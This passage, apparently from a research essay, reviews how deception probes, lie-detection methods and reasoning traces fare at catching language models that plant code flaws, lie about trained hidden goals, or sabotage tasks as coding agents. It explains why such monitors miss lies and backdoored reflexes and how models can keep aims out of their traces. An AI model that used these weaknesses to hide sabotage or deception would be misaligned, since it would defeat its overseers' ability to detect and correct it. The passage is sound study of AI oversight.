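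As a rough guide, suppose the same were true of code, so that a model would always recognise a flaw it had planted and would recognise an accidental one 61% of the time. A correct answer in the fresh conversation would then favour planting by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.61, or about 1.6. This fits the finding that models can often recognise their own invented packages. A wrong answer would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recognise the flaw or might be continuing the deception.

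### How deception probes work

A probe avoids asking the model for a verdict and reads its activations instead. Researchers first collect examples that they can label as honest or deceptive. They run these through the model and record the activations, usually from one layer, as a list of numbers $h$. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each number, and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

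$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers choose a threshold that ordinary text rarely exceeds, for example in 1% of cases. Finally, they test the probe on kinds of deception missing from its training examples. This step matters most because a classifier with thousands of inputs can nearly always find some difference that separates its training examples.

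Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the best-known study, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the 2025 study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a detection rate of 86.7% at the same false-positive rate on a set of role-playing examples. None of these figures comes from generated code.

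### Why probes fail on new kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers lies that models tell for different reasons, some under instructions and some after special training. Cooney and colleagues describe its results as near chance in many settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six types of probe on four of the benchmark's datasets and found average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48. A probe trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

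The information needed to detect each kind of lie was therefore present, but in a different form each time. In one dataset, models falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, and a standard linear probe scored about 0.14, consistently ranking honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in models' activations that encode deception, which may explain this result.

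Another reason is that probes can learn from their examples to detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They compared the answers "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, so they were mostly tracking whether the model had followed instructions. The exception scored 0.956 but did badly elsewhere.

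This is a serious problem for research on planted flaws, because researchers usually instruct models to plant them. A model that plants a flaw to pursue its own goal might instead be going against its prompt, so a probe that tracks compliance could react in opposite ways to the two cases. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which instructions and truth often conflicted, and it scored at least 0.976 on all their tests with the same model. They expect that other misleading cues remain.

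Cooney and colleagues avoided instructions by training models to behave in a certain way and deny it. They made 13 such models and, when they collected the models' answers, removed any whose reasoning trace gave no clear sign that the model knew about the behaviour. For each method, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers:

| Method | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
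|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last method comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which showed that a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions could reveal an earlier lie. The method did no better than chance on lies that models had been trained to tell.

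One of the trained behaviours was to invent academic citations in answers about AI safety. This is close to the problem of a disguised exploit, since the output looks like an ordinary hallucination but the model was deliberately trained to produce it. The researchers tested whether their methods could detect the model's denials when someone asked about the habit, but they did not compare the invented citations with ones that an ordinary model makes up by accident.

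Features labelled as deceptive have not worked well either. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which lying about their team was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. When they examined some of the models with sparse autoencoders, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" rarely activated during the lies, and adjusting more than 100 deception-related features didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying.

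The same study found that unlabelled features separated responses that carried out insider trades from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned topics such as financial transactions and trade execution, so they may reflect the response's topic rather than its dishonesty. The samples were small (2 to 30 games per model), and the study gives no false-positive rate. It shows that a feature's label is an unreliable guide, but it does not rule out that the models have some internal sign of lying.

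### Sabotage by coding agents

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results on code in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. They then tested the probes on tool-using agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

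The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best language models monitoring the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. For one Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

Part of this advantage may come from the set-up, because the agents had been told about the hidden task and their activations could carry that instruction forward, while the monitors couldn't see it. A deployed model that had acquired a harmful goal in training would have no such instruction for its activations to carry. Hollinsworth and colleagues also say they aim to detect statements a model believes to be false, not deceptive intent. The harmless examples in the test were ordinary steps by honest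 agents, so it doesn't show how the probes would respond to an honest agent that had just written a security hole by mistake.

The researchers tested goals that came from training. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and a probe distinguished their denials with an AUROC of 0.995 even without the reasoning traces. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of eight such models. One model was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, for whom the model behaved normally. A backdoored model might look just as honest to such a probe until its trigger appeared.

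The probes also detected false answers about politically sensitive topics in models developed in China, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The researchers didn't test the probes on code written for politically sensitive customers. That test would usefully extend CrowdStrike's experiment, although the probes might not detect weaker code if the model makes no false statement.

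A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified output by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. False alarms are also more likely over a long run. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an honest agent would set off at least one in 33% of 20-turn runs.

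The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of the agents' actions. The signal therefore came from the visible record, not from Gemini's internal state. Such a probe can help find suspicious behaviour, but it can't reveal a motive that left no evidence in the record.

### What reasoning traces can reveal

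A reasoning trace can contain much more direct evidence. If a model writes that it will switch off the certificate check so that it can read the data later, there is little doubt about the line's purpose. Smith and colleagues accept such explicit statements as generally clear evidence of deception. A reader still has to check whether the prompt asked for a flaw or set up a fictional scene. The DeepSeek and MiniMax traces contain nothing so explicit.

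Cooney and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning traces of their 13 trained models, and it detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any of the other methods. This is partly because, to check that the models were lying, they had removed answers whose traces didn't clearly reveal the hidden behaviour. A model that also kept its aims out of its trace would be harder to catch.

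Reasoning traces often leave out what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers knew the hint had influenced the answer because they had added it themselves, but nobody has that knowledge about a real line of code.

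If a model that planted flaws also mentioned its reason 25% of the time, and a model that made accidental ones never mentioned such a reason, a trace without one would be 75% as likely to come from the first model as from the second. That likelihood ratio of 0.75 is very weak evidence of innocence. The 25% is only an illustration, because a hint in a quiz is quite different from a plan to sabotage a program, and newer models may report their reasons more or less often.

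A model's stated reasoning would probably not mention a planted flaw. Adding `verify=False` takes only a few tokens and needs no written planning. A poisoned model may also have learned to produce the flaw as a reflex, in which case it has no plan to write down, even though an attacker planted the flaw. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, which may be carrying out a conditioned response without trying to deceive anyone. Deception probes could miss these flaws for the same reason.

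Training can also make reasoning traces less informative. A model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out without changing what it does. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several cases in which developers of leading models accidentally put pressure on the reasoning trace during training.

An innocent explanation in a trace needs testing too. Suppose a model writes that it turned off the certificate check because the server's certificate is self-signed. A researcher could repeat the request with a server whose certificate is valid. If the model still turns off the check, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The model could still be acting out of habit, so this test can expose a false explanation but can't establish a harmful purpose.

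### The missing comparison

Each of these studies separates two groups of examples, but none of them separates planted flaws from accidental ones:

| Study | What the method had to detect | What it had to leave alone | Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | False denials of a trained behaviour | Honest answers to similar questions | No |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Steps towards a hidden task | Steps by honest agents, or before the sabotage began | Yes |
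| Wiryadi | Vulnerable functions | Repaired versions | Yes |
| *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* | Prompts that lead to broken or insecure code | Prompts that lead to working, secure code | Yes |

A direct test of a probe would compare accidental and deliberate cases of the same vulnerability. Researchers could collect programs in which an ordinary model accidentally disabled a certificate check, and programs in which a copy trained to sabotage certain users disabled it in code written for them. The sabotage should come from training, so that the probe can't detect it from an instruction in the prompt. If the probe flagged none of 300 independent accidental flaws, its false-positive rate on such flaws would probably be at most 1%.

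The test would also need flaws that a user had openly requested, for example for a security class. The model would include these flaws deliberately but not hide them. A probe that reacted equally to requested and hidden flaws would be detecting that the model recognized the code as insecure, not that it intended to harm the user.
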